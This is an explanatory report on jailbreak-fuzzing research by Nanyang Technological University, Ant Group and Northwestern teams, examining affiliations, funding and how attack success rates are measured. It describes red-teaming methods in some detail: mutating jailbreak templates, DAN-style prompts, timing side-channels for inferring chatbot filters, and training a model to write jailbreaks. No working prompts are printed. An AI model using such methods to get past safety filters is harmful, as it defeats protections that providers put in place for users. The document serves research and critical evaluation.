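# Company security labs and cross-border teams in Chinese research on jailbreak fuzzing

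## Jailbreaks, fuzzing and how to read a paper's affiliations

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce content its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. Jailbreak fuzzing is an automated search for such inputs. A program starts with prompts written by people, varies them, sends the variants to a model and keeps the ones that succeed. The idea comes from software testing, where fuzzing has been a common way to find security flaws since the 1990s. Security researchers had applied it to chatbots by September 2023, when the preprint *GPTFUZZER* appeared. Much of the early work came from international teams of company and university researchers, who worked at Chinese technology companies, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and at universities in mainland China, the United States and Australia.

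### Why people look for jailbreaks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting" attacks, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who sends the system queries. It uses separate terms for hiding instructions in material the model will read (indirect prompt injection) and for retraining a model until it stops refusing (fine-tuning circumvention).

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and after release they may also filter its inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. A model that fails when a researcher runs it alone may therefore resist jailbreaks better inside a commercial service, so results from one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

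Many of the attacks in this literature use a jailbreak template, a reusable text with a gap where the attacker can insert different forbidden questions. Developers want to find working templates before other people do, so that they can train the model against them. This is part of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures in order to improve it. But a template can stop working when the model changes. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one that worked on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and failed after an upgrade. Testing the upgraded model requires new templates, and writing them by hand is slow.

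Outside researchers look for jailbreaks partly because they have few other ways to check a developer's claims. They usually have only black-box access to a commercial chatbot, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal states. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes it easier to study. But misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

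### The fuzzing cycle

The word "fuzz" dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) trace the history from there and list Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had made fuzzing part of their own development work. They define fuzzing as running a program on inputs outside the range it expects, and fuzz testing as using fuzzing to check whether the program violates a security policy.

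A fuzzer starts from inputs called seeds, which are usually well formed and are kept in a seed pool. In each round it picks one seed, either at random or by a rule that favours seeds that have done well before. It alters the seed to make a new input and runs the target on it. A judge, which software testers call an oracle, then decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. In jailbreak research, the judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Many fuzzers return successful variants to the pool so that later rounds can build on them, and the loop repeats until the time or query budget runs out. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) describes much the same loop for operating systems, with a bug analyser that sorts the crashes at the end.

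Security researchers had good reasons to think that fuzzing would work on chatbots. Fuzzers at first looked for crashes, but Manès and colleagues point out that they can check any security policy whose violation shows up when the program runs, and that in theory a focus on security changes only the choice of oracle. A rule against producing certain content is such a policy, because a violation appears in the text of the response. They also observe that people other than a program's developer are more likely to use fuzzers, since ordinary testing tools tend to assume access to the source code. A researcher with black-box access to somebody else's chatbot is in that position. Seeds were also plentiful, because people had already written and collected jailbreak templates by hand.

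Some fuzzing techniques do not transfer to chatbots. Many modern fuzzers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that an input reaches, and count reaching new code as progress even when nothing breaks. Testing a chatbot produces no such signal. Randomly changing characters works well enough on file formats but tends to turn a paragraph of English into nonsense. Yu and colleagues therefore used a language model to vary the prompts and trained a second model to judge the results.

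A crash is unambiguous, but two careful people can disagree about whether a vague or half-hearted answer counts as a successful jailbreak. If the judge makes mistakes, the fuzzer will also search in the wrong places, because it keeps variants that only looked successful.

### What an attack success rate counts

Papers in this field report their results mainly as an attack success rate, the share of test questions or queries that yield a forbidden answer. Whether the denominator is questions or queries can greatly change the rate, as an invented example shows.

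Suppose a team has 100 forbidden questions and five templates. It tries each template once with each question and gets 500 responses from the target model (the model under attack). The best template succeeds on 40 questions, and the other four succeed on 30, 25, 20 and 10. Many of these successes are on the same questions, and 70 of the 100 questions have at least one template that works.

| What the team counts | Out of | Rate |
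| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on which the best single template succeeds | 100 questions | 40% |
| Questions on which any of the five templates succeeds | 100 questions | 70% |
| Successful responses | 500 responses | 25% |
| Templates that succeed at least once | 5 templates | 100% |

All four figures correctly describe the same afternoon's work, and published papers use all four kinds of count. Yu and colleagues report a rate for a single template and an "ensemble" rate for a small group of templates, which correspond to the 40% and the 70%. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues report a query success rate and a prompt success rate, which correspond to the 25% and the 100%. It would be a mistake to compare numbers from the two papers without checking the denominators.

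Repetition has a similar effect. A chatbot normally chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is about 98%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published test on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an established rival 0.31. The original researchers had scored the most promising of 392 responses to each question for the new attack, but only a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 questions from another study and put them to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak template. When they asked each question 50 times at a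 high-randomness setting, 83% of the questions produced at least one response that their judge counted as a success. They note that the other study used a different judge, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.88 scored by its best attack. Still, the result suggests that a good part of an attack's apparent success may come from trying many times.

The judge's errors feed into the rate as well. Write α for the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of genuine successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is then

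TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of the successes on one model but counts 30% of the failures as successes, that model's measured rate is 0.6. On the other model, the judge might catch 76% of the successes and miscount 16% of the failures, which gives a measured rate of 0.46. A reader would conclude that the second model is safer, although the measured rates differ only because the judge makes different errors on each model.

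The test questions don't always deserve the label "forbidden" either. In the set of 160 questions, ten were supposed to violate the providers' rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten with OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless, so getting a model to answer either of the last two doesn't show that a jailbreak worked.

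The older papers are still useful because a single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, however low the attack's success rate. But scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, since developers have superseded the models tested. They help show what each team was trying to do, but are much less useful for ranking methods or judging any model on sale today. The same caution applies to transfer tests, in which researchers try prompts developed against one model on others, because a high score may reflect a weakness that the models shared only at that time.

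### Which institutions count as Chinese

The institutions behind these papers do different kinds of work, which affects what they are likely to want from a jailbreak study.

A company security lab looks for weaknesses in software, including chatbots, whether the software is the company's own or somebody else's. A company AI research lab builds or improves models, so it may have its own product to defend and to compare with competitors' products. In a university group, a professor works with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly on grants, and publishing is one of the main aims. A joint laboratory operates under a standing agreement between a company and a university about staff, money or premises. One paper with authors from both sides does not show that a joint laboratory exists, since two people can write a paper together without any agreement between their employers.

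The title page alone often doesn't show whether an author works in a security lab or an AI lab. *LLM-Fuzzer*, for instance, lists Xingwei Lin's affiliation on its first page as "Ant Group", the Chinese financial technology company, with no department.

"Chinese" here refers only to universities in mainland China and companies headquartered in China. This report does not go by an author's name or presumed nationality, because neither shows who employed the author or where the work took place. It identifies Singaporean, Australian and US institutions by country. *MASTERKEY* lists one Chinese institution, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and three others: Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the University of New South Wales in Australia and Virginia Tech in the United States. *LLM-Fuzzer* lists a Chinese company and a US university, Northwestern.

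### What affiliation and funding lines can establish

A paper's affiliation line gives each author's institution. It is good evidence that the author had a tie to that institution around the time of publication, and it can alert a reader to a possible interest. For example, *Comparison requires valid measurement* has six authors, all at Microsoft, which sells access to language models and so has a stake in how their safety is measured. That stake has no bearing on whether the arithmetic above is correct. An affiliation line is poor evidence of what the institution itself wanted. The 2018 fuzzing survey has seven authors, one of whom was at Naver, a Korean internet company, but a reader can't infer from this that Naver asked for the survey.

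Affiliations also go out of date quickly, and institutions sometimes revise them after publication. In April 2025, NIST replaced the PDF of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which contains its definition of a jailbreak, with a corrected version. Some author affiliations had changed because companies had been acquired or institutions renamed. Two copies of the same report can therefore list different affiliations for the same author.

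Footnotes can reveal a tie that the affiliation line leaves out. *LLM-Fuzzer* lists its first author, Jiahao Yu, under Northwestern University alone, but according to a footnote he did part of the work during an internship at Ant Group. The internship makes the company look more like a second workplace for the project than just the employer of a co-author, although the footnote's word "partially" could mean a few weeks or most of a year.

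Papers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements. Yu and colleagues thank the Ant Group Research Intern Program for its support and add that the views are the author's and not necessarily the funder's. This establishes that Ant Group supported the research, but not how much it gave or whether the money went on a stipend, computing time or fees for querying commercial models. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng and colleagues credit Singapore's Ministry of Education, Nanyang Technological University's engineering college and Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre. The paper's affiliations also include universities in mainland China, Australia and the US, but it names no funders from those places, so affiliations are not a reliable guide to where funding came from. A missing funding statement doesn't mean that the work was unfunded either, because employers pay salaries whether or not anyone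 thanks them.

Some papers also describe responsible disclosure, which means telling a system's owner about a weakness before publishing it. Yu and colleagues state that they informed the organisations behind the commercial models they tested. This is the researchers' own account of their conduct, and it does not show whether any of those organisations changed anything in response.

The internship footnote and funding statement in *LLM-Fuzzer* do not show who chose the target models or whose account paid for the queries, which matter most for judging company influence. A methods section may give reasons for the choice of targets. Those reasons are better evidence than a guess based on the authors' employers, though researchers can leave out a sponsor's preferences. The internship footnote also does not show whether Ant Group ever used the tool. Establishing that would require a statement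 from the company, or a product or internal test that demonstrably contains the tool.

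## The Nanyang Technological University team, 2022 to 2024

*MASTERKEY* has nine authors, five of whom worked at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Most of those five had earlier worked with staff of Chinese companies to build tools for finding faults in web services, and one of the companies, Huawei, used one of the tools. The jailbreak papers that followed in 2023 used many of the same methods but had no company authors.

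### Web testing with Huawei and Qi An Xin

Online services usually offer an API (application programming interface), through which other programs can request data or actions. Testing an API automatically is hard because requests often have to arrive in a particular sequence. In a common teaching example, a program can't order a pet through a pet shop's API until an earlier request has added that pet to the shop's list.

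Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed Morest, a tool that works out the order in which to send requests from the service's specification, a machine-readable list of the requests the service accepts. Morest builds a graph of which requests depend on which, follows it to generate sequences of requests, and corrects it using the service's responses. It needs only black-box access. The team compared it with three rival tools on six open-source services, with five runs of eight hours for each tool. Morest found 44 bugs, 13 of which the rivals missed. When the paper came out, developers had confirmed two, both in the code-hosting service Bitbucket.

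Four of the paper's nine authors were at NTU: Yi Liu, Yuekang Li, Gelei Deng and Yang Liu. All four later worked on *MASTERKEY*. The other five were at Huawei Technologies, the Chinese telecommunications company, or its cloud computing arm. But in the acknowledgements, Liu and colleagues credit only public funding from Singapore, through the National Research Foundation's cybersecurity programme and the Ministry of Education.

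In October 2022, three of the NTU authors and colleagues from Huawei presented Morest again, in the industry programme of a software engineering conference. They described it as a testing framework designed and built within Huawei. By their own account, they had used it to find 83 previously unknown bugs in ten services, and the developers had confirmed and fixed all of them.

The next tool, *Nautilus* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), looks for vulnerabilities in web APIs. The team first collected 609 known vulnerabilities and found that 499 of them, or 82%, took more than one request to trigger. Existing scanners tested one request at a time, so they could not find these. Nautilus adds notes to a service's specification about how requests fit together, explores the service, and then tries known kinds of attack in the right sequence. On nine real services it found 23 new vulnerabilities,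 three of them in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers reported all 23 to the vendors, who confirmed and fixed them.

Deng's co-authors from NTU were Yuekang Li, Yi Liu, Tianwei Zhang and Yang Liu. A sixth author, Zhiyi Zhang, worked in the CodeSafe team of Qi An Xin, a Chinese cybersecurity company. Two more came from China's emergency response team for industrial control systems and the China Academy of Railway Sciences. Deng and colleagues promised to release the source code "in accordance with our industrial collaborator", presumably Qi An Xin. The phrase is vague, but it suggests a company had some say over what the team could publish.

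### What carried over to chatbots

The team already had experience with black-box testing. In *Morest*, Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that outsiders may not have access to a cloud service's code, which is equally true of a commercial chatbot.

*Nautilus* also addressed what counts as a failure. Morest looked for server error codes, which are easy to recognise. Security holes are harder to spot because a service can hand over something it shouldn't while appearing to work normally. Nautilus therefore compares the content and structure of responses before and after an attack. Jailbreaks are similarly hard to detect because the chatbot replies without any error.

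The researchers also approached jailbreaks in the same order as in *Nautilus*, where they classified known vulnerabilities before designing a tool. Their study of existing jailbreak prompts came in May 2023, and their automated attack followed in July. Deng and colleagues make the connection themselves in *MASTERKEY*, where they call chatbots "an emerging category of web applications" and cite both Morest papers and *Nautilus*.

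But a chatbot has no specification that lists its valid requests and no dependency graph to follow, so the team took its starting inputs from a public website.

### The prompt study of May 2023

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a site where users shared prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. The prompts were posted from 11 February 2023 onward, and the collection was complete by 27 April. Seven of the authors were at NTU, Yuekang Li was at the University of New South Wales, and Ying Zhang was at Virginia Tech; none worked for a company.

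Three of the authors sorted the 78 prompts independently and then met to settle their differences. They identified ten patterns in three broad types, and a prompt could belong to more than one type. In 76 of the prompts (about 97%), the user pretended, setting up a fictional situation around the question. About 18% of the prompts claimed special privileges, and 6% disguised the question as a different task.

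The team also wrote 40 forbidden questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy disallowed. They put every question to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 five times with each of 78 prompts, making 31,200 queries in total, and judged the responses by hand. They reported that the queries cost $402.21, or a little over one cent each, so a university group could carry out a study of this size without a company's money. The possible distress to the people reading the responses was a more serious concern than the cost. Liu and colleagues gave them content warnings, let them opt out and offered counselling afterwards.

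The counts for the individual categories add up to 13,603 successes in 15,600 attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo (87.2%) and 11,638 in 15,600 on GPT-4 (74.6%). In the text of the paper, however, 87.20% appears as GPT-4's rate. The introduction also has an overall figure of 86.3%, although the two models' combined counts give 80.9%. The counts are therefore a better source for quoting the study's results than the percentages in the text.

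Even the corrected rates overstate how well the jailbreaks worked, because GPT-4 answered questions in two of the eight forbidden categories without any jailbreak. Asked about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, it answered 25 times out of 25 in each category. Liu and colleagues noticed this and declined to draw conclusions about either category, but the averages still include the successes. Without these two categories, the rate falls to 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.1% on GPT-4.

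In other categories, the jailbreak prompts clearly increased compliance. GPT-4 refused all 25 plain requests for help with fraud or deception, but complied in 1,491 of 1,950 attempts that used jailbreak prompts. It resisted most on harmful content, such as harassment and hate, where the prompts succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 73% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The study also has some evidence on how users improved their prompts. One well-known family, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), went through a series of numbered versions. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, which the researchers date nine days later, succeeded in all 200. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having learned to block the older versions. If their dates are right, that can't be the whole explanation, because version 7.0 has the same date as 5.0 and succeeded 196 times. Users were already revising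 prompts by hand, roughly as a fuzzer does automatically.

The team published the 78 prompts and the results on a website. This saved other researchers the work of collecting and checking them, and a team from Ant Group and Northwestern University soon reused them.

### MasterKey's authors and funding

The *MASTERKEY* preprint appeared in July 2023, and the team presented the paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego in February 2024. Deng and Yi Liu share first authorship. In a press release, NTU Singapore (2023) identified both as doctoral students and Yang Liu as the professor who led the study. The two other NTU authors were Tianwei Zhang and Zefeng Li. Yuekang Li, the corresponding author, was at the University of New South Wales. Kailong Wang and Haoyu Wang were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in mainland China, and Ying Zhang was at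 Virginia Tech.

The Australian affiliation looks much more like the result of one researcher changing jobs than a partnership between two universities. Yuekang Li was at NTU when he was the corresponding author of *Morest* and *Nautilus*. By the May 2023 prompt study he had an affiliation in New South Wales, and he went on working with the same people.

None of the group's four papers places the other three, Ying Zhang and the two Huazhong researchers, at NTU. Zhang had worked on the May study, so the group's tie with Virginia Tech is older than *MASTERKEY*. The author lists don't show how the three came to work with the group. They may have been former colleagues or students of somebody in it, or they may have met its members through their research.

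The funding was Singaporean and public, and the National Supercomputing Centre provided part of the computing. Deng and colleagues name no company as a funder. That alone is weak evidence that no company was involved, because *Morest* had five Huawei authors and no Huawei funding statement either. But *MASTERKEY* has no company authors, and a university could have afforded the work, since the team trained its model on a single server with eight A100 processors, a type widely used for AI at the time. Companies probably had no direct part in it.

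A company partner would also have had less to offer than in the web-testing projects, where Huawei could supply services to test and developers to fix the bugs. Anyone could open an account with ChatGPT or Bard.

### Old prompts on four chatbots

The May study had covered only OpenAI's models. For *MASTERKEY*, the team ran a preliminary study on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat to see whether existing prompts worked on other companies' chatbots.

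This time the researchers first checked which rules the providers enforced. They drew up ten categories of forbidden content from the providers' policies, wrote five questions for each, and asked the questions without a jailbreak. In four categories, every provider had a ban and enforced it: illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy, and adult content. The team used only these four, which removed the problem that had inflated the averages in May.

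The 85 prompts came partly from the May study and partly from the website it had drawn on. The team replaced any mention of ChatGPT in a prompt with the name of the chatbot being tested. They combined each prompt with 5 questions in each of 4 categories and ran 10 rounds on each of 4 chatbots, which makes 68,000 queries, and again reviewed the responses by hand. On average the prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat.

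These percentages don't quite match the study's design. GPT-3.5's 21.12% corresponds to an average of 359 successes per category out of 1,700 attempts, but 5 questions, 85 prompts and 10 rounds should give 4,250 attempts. If 4,250 is the right denominator, GPT-3.5's rate drops to about 8%. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable, because all four rates were calculated from the same 1,700 attempts. The prompts succeeded an average of 359 times per category on GPT-3.5 and about seven times on Bard.

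The rates on OpenAI's models are also far below those of a few months earlier. On harmful content, a category in both studies, the rate fell from 73% to 14% for GPT-3.5 and from 45% to 4% for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor results of old prompts to undisclosed defences, but there is no way to tell how much of the overall drop was due to changes OpenAI made. The team had also written new questions and moved from OpenAI's developer interface to the chatbots, which may have had extra filters, and the denominator is in doubt.

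The low scores on Bard and Bing Chat are easier to interpret. Users had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, and changing the name in a prompt does not adapt it to a different system. Bard and Bing Chat also refused requests in general terms, which gave users almost no information for improving a prompt, while OpenAI's models stated which policy a request had broken.

Deng and colleagues again borrowed from web security by timing the chatbots' replies, much as attackers use response times in some attacks on databases to learn about a hidden system. Bard normally took 3.4 to 10.5 seconds on average, depending on the length of the answer, but 1.1 to 1.4 seconds when a request began with forbidden material. Bing Chat's response times fell similarly. The researchers concluded that both services checked their answers while generating them and stopped as soon as they found a violation.

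The researchers also concluded that neither service checked the user's input, but the evidence for this is less direct. It comes mainly from a second test, in which the forbidden material came later in the request and response times showed no overall difference. Three of the eight comparisons did show a statistically significant difference, but in all three the response was slower than normal. An input filter would have made it faster, so the conclusion is reasonable. Google and Microsoft had not disclosed how their filters worked, and the researchers present their account as an approximation.

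### MasterKey's results

MasterKey fine-tunes Vicuna 13B, an open-weight language model, on known jailbreak prompts so that it can write new ones, and rewards those that succeed on several chatbots. The training data included the 85 existing prompts, versions of them rewritten by ChatGPT, and one prompt that the researchers wrote after studying Bard and Bing Chat.

MasterKey's method is close to fuzzing, but it uses the chatbots' feedback to train the model that writes the variants, instead of returning successful variants to a seed pool.

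For the main test, the team had MasterKey, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an untrained copy of Vicuna each write ten variants of each of the 85 prompts. They then tried every variant with each of 20 forbidden questions on the four chatbots, for a total of 272,000 queries. The table averages the rates that Deng and colleagues report for the four categories of question, and omits the two models that produced the weaker variants.

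| Chatbot under attack | Existing prompts | Variants by GPT-4 | Variants by MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Average of the four | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

The overall success rate of 21.58% is the plain average of the four chatbots, and GPT-3.5 raises it considerably. On each of the other three, MasterKey's prompts succeeded about one time in seven. The results on Bard (14.51%) and Bing Chat (13.63%) matter more than the average because the old prompts had hardly worked on either. Deng and colleagues believed they were the first to jailbreak the two services.

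It is less clear what produced those gains. In the team's tests, MasterKey did better than versions that lacked part of its training, so the training evidently helped. But MasterKey had also learned from a prompt that the researchers had designed around the defences of Bard and Bing Chat, and GPT-4 had no such help. The published comparisons don't separate the benefit of automation from the benefit of the researchers' knowledge of how the filters behaved. My guess is that this knowledge accounts for much of the improvement on Bard and Bing Chat, since GPT-4's variants did fairly well on OpenAI's models and poorly everywhere else.

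NTU Singapore told the press that MasterKey's prompts were three times more effective than prompts generated by language models. That is true of the average of the three models it was compared with, but untrained Vicuna lowered that average by scoring only 1.4%, partly because it sometimes failed to rewrite the prompt at all. MasterKey was a little under twice as effective as GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

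Deng and colleagues report that 21.58% of queries succeeded and that 26.05% of the generated prompts succeeded at least once. If both figures are averages over the same queries, a prompt that worked at all worked about four times in five. The researchers also observe that a few very effective prompts accounted for much of the success. An attacker can therefore do better than the average suggests by discarding the failures and reusing the few prompts that work.

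After the tests, the team informed the providers and withheld its full set of jailbreak prompts, a more cautious policy than in May. It also tried a small sample of translated prompts on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but did not include that result in the 21.58%.

In all these figures, a success means that the chatbot tried to answer a forbidden question. The researchers did not check whether the answer was correct, so a chatbot that gave a nonsensical answer to a question about making malware would count as jailbroken, as would one that supplied working code. This definition suits a study of whether safeguards hold, because the provider meant the chatbot to refuse in both cases. It also spares the researchers from testing dangerous instructions. But it makes the 14.51% rate on Bard an upper limit on how often these prompts obtained anything useful, and the true figure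 could be much lower.

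## Ant Group and Northwestern University, 2023 to 2024

Within four months of the Nanyang group's prompt study, a team at Ant Group and Northwestern University in Illinois had turned almost all of the study's 78 prompts into seeds for a fuzzer. The team described it in the preprint *GPTFUZZER*, which they posted in September 2023 and revised until June 2024. In August 2024 they presented a reworked version, *LLM-Fuzzer*, at the USENIX Security Symposium in Philadelphia, a leading academic computer security conference. The four authors were Jiahao Yu, Zheng Yu and Xinyu Xing of Northwestern and Xingwei Lin of Ant Group.

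### The internship and Ant Group's part in the work

The papers don't describe the terms of Jiahao Yu's internship at Ant Group. In a typical research internship, a company pays a doctoral student a stipend for a few months and has one of its researchers supervise the project. The student stays enrolled at the university, where the thesis adviser often remains involved and is listed as the last author. The company gets research that its own staff may not have time for and a chance to assess a potential hire. Besides the stipend, the student often gets computing power, but usually needs the company's permission to publish.

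If this internship followed the usual pattern, Lin supervised Yu or worked with him at Ant, and Xing was Yu's adviser at Northwestern. Neither paper confirms those roles or explains who contributed what. The conference paper lists Lin only under Ant Group, but *GPTFUZZER* lists him under both Ant Group and Zhejiang University, in mainland China. He may have been a company researcher studying for a degree, or a university researcher with a second post at the company. Either way, the project had a tie to a Chinese university that the conference paper doesn't show.

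The team's thanks to Ant also vary between versions. One version of the preprint credits the Ant Group Research Intern Program, as the conference paper does. In another, the team writes that the project "would not have been possible" without Ant's generous support. People exaggerate in acknowledgements, so the stronger wording may mean little more than the plainer one, but it suggests that Ant provided something the team considered important.

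It is harder to tell who chose the problem. Yu and colleagues give a general reason for the research, that writing new templates by hand is slow. They don't mention any need of Ant's, and none of the models they attacked was an Ant product. The interest may have come from Northwestern. In November 2023, two months after the fuzzing preprint, Jiahao Yu and Xing published a study with three other researchers, but not Lin, on prompt injection in more than 200 customised versions of ChatGPT. Yu may have brought the subject to Ant, but since this study came later, he could just as well have picked it up there.

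### What the team took from Nanyang

The team removed templates that a person would have to rewrite for each new question, and converted other templates that relied on a longer conversation into single messages. This left 77 of the Nanyang prompts.

For the preprint, the team drew 100 forbidden questions from two public datasets, one by the Nanyang group and the other by researchers at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. An appendix gives the split as 14 and 86. The 86 must be from Anthropic's dataset, since the Nanyang group had written only 40 questions.

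The team first tried all 77 templates unchanged. *GPTFUZZER* reports that at least one template worked on ChatGPT for each of the 100 questions, and the best single template worked for 99. On average, 22 templates worked on ChatGPT per question. Vicuna 7B was more vulnerable, with an average of 57. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more resistant than either. The templates worked for only 54 of the questions on it, and 47 of the 77 never worked.

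On ChatGPT, the fuzzer had almost nothing left to improve, because the templates that Jailbreak Chat users had written and the Nanyang group had collected already worked. Llama 2 was a better test. Even when the team started the fuzzer with only the 47 templates that had failed on every question, it got the model to answer 21 of the 46 questions on which all 77 templates had failed.

For the conference paper, the team also compared LLM-Fuzzer with the Nanyang group's MasterKey, testing how well each method's templates transferred to twelve further models. LLM-Fuzzer did better, but the comparison was uneven. Yu and colleagues followed MasterKey's published procedure to produce variants of five popular templates, while LLM-Fuzzer's five templates were the best it had found in a search of 150,000 queries on three models. MasterKey might have done better if the team had used it to produce hundreds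 of variants and kept the best. The test shows that the best templates from a long search transfer better than a handful of rewritten prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is better for the same number of queries.

### Four people and 7,700 responses

The fuzzer makes too many queries for people to read every response, so the team trained a model to judge them. They asked ChatGPT 100 questions with each of the 77 templates, and four of the researchers labelled the 7,700 responses by hand. This took about three days, or around 45 seconds per response if they divided the work equally and worked eight hours a day. They discussed and voted on ambiguous cases, but do not report how often they disagreed.

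*GPTFUZZER* has a fuller account of what the labels meant. The team distinguished four kinds of response:

- a full refusal;
- a partial refusal, in which the chatbot plays the role that the template asks for but holds back the forbidden content;
- partial compliance, in which it supplies the content along with a warning;
- full compliance.

Partial and full compliance counted as successes. This is sensible because a warning doesn't remove the forbidden content that comes with it. Partial refusals are difficult to classify, since they can sound like a successful jailbreak without containing anything forbidden.

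The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 80% of the labelled responses and tested it on the remaining 1,540. Its output matched the human labels on 96.16% of the test responses. It correctly classified 94.12% of the successes and misclassified 2.71% of the failures as successes. These rates imply that the test set contained about 545 successes and 995 failures, and that RoBERTa misclassified 32 of the successes and 27 of the failures.

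GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 92.01% of the same responses. Some of RoBERTa's lead may come from learning the labelers' habits, since it was trained on thousands of labels by the same four people, while GPT-4 worked only from written instructions. A simple rule that searched for common refusal phrases did much worse, missing about two-thirds of the successes.

Speed was a stronger reason to choose RoBERTa. RoBERTa judged the 1,540 responses in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took an hour and 27 minutes. At those rates, judging 50,000 responses would take RoBERTa about 20 minutes and GPT-4 about two days.

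The accuracy figure shows only that the judge could handle new questions in familiar templates. The team made sure that no question appeared in both the training and the test responses, but all 77 templates appeared in both. During fuzzing, the judge had to handle new templates and, in many cases, responses from a different company's model. The accuracy and error rates for RoBERTa are exactly the same in the conference paper as in the preprint, so the team probably reused the judge, or at least did not test it again on responses from the newer targets.

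### Questions that no seed could unlock

For the conference paper, Yu and colleagues made the task harder. They drew questions from the two datasets until they had 100 that none of the 77 templates could get either Llama-2-7B-Chat or the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer. They then ran two experiments on each model.

In one setting, the fuzzer worked on a single question at a time and stopped when the judge accepted a response or after 500 queries. In the other, it searched for templates that worked on many questions. It tried each new template on all 100 questions, so its limit of 50,000 queries allowed for 500 templates.

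| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions unlocked one at a time, out of 100 | 96.85 | 90.00 |
| Average queries per question | 225 | 345 |
| Average tokens per question | 64,010 | 82,730 |
| Stated cost per question | $0.048 | $0.062 |
| Questions unlocked by the best single template | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Questions unlocked by at least one of the best five | 93.1% | 85.0% |

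(Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text.) Yu and colleagues say the figures are averages of five runs. Five whole numbers can't average 96.85, so the team must have run or counted something differently, though the difference is too small to matter.

Yu and colleagues compare these results with a score of zero for the original templates. The templates scored zero because the researchers had removed every question on which any template worked. This fairly tests whether the fuzzer could succeed where its seed templates failed, but it exaggerates the gap, since the seeds would have succeeded on some questions in an ordinary set.

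The fuzzer could also make up to 500 attempts at each question, while only 77 unchanged templates had failed on it. Yu and colleagues do not report how the unchanged templates would have done with 500 attempts, so readers can't separate the benefit of new wording from the benefit of more attempts.

The results for the best single template have a different weakness, because the team picked it from up to 500 templates by their scores on the 100 questions, then reported those same scores. Some templates will have scored well partly by luck, and picking the highest scorer favours them. For the preprint, the team had guarded against this by searching with 20 questions and testing on 80 others. In one of those tests on Llama 2, the best template's success rate fell from 85% on the 20 questions to 54% on the 80. In three other tests, which used different selections of seeds, the change ranged from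 a 15-point fall to a 2.5-point rise. The 57.8% in the conference paper might therefore be lower on new questions. The score for five templates together is probably more stable.

Yu and colleagues also used Llama 2 to test how much parts of the fuzzer contributed. The full version chose seeds with a rule that favoured templates with a record of success but still tried the others. Choosing seeds at random instead lowered the best template's score from 57.8% to 34.3%. Removing any one of the five ways of varying a template lowered the score by between two and six points. The full version's score varied by about three points from run to run, so the smaller of these differences could be chance.

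### Who could afford it

At the stated prices, running all 100 questions cost about $4.80 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and $6.20 on Llama 2. These figures may be a little low, because they allow fewer than 300 tokens per query for the request for a new variant, the finished prompt and the response. But even if the real cost was several times higher, a student could have paid it, so the queries did not require company funding. The same was true of the Nanyang group's prompt study.

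The rest of the work required more resources. By the time of the preprint, the team had used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens, which would cost about $225 at the rate implied by the later paper, though 2023 prices may have been different. They ran their experiments on a server with eight A100 processors, similar to the one used for MasterKey, and do not say who owned it. Labelling took up to twelve working days of researchers' time, and somebody must also have spent months designing the fuzzer and writing more than 2,000 lines of code.

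If the project really would have been impossible without Ant, Yu's stipend and the hardware are much more likely reasons than a few hundred dollars in fees. A university with a suitable server and funding for a student could have provided the same support, as Nanyang had done for MasterKey.

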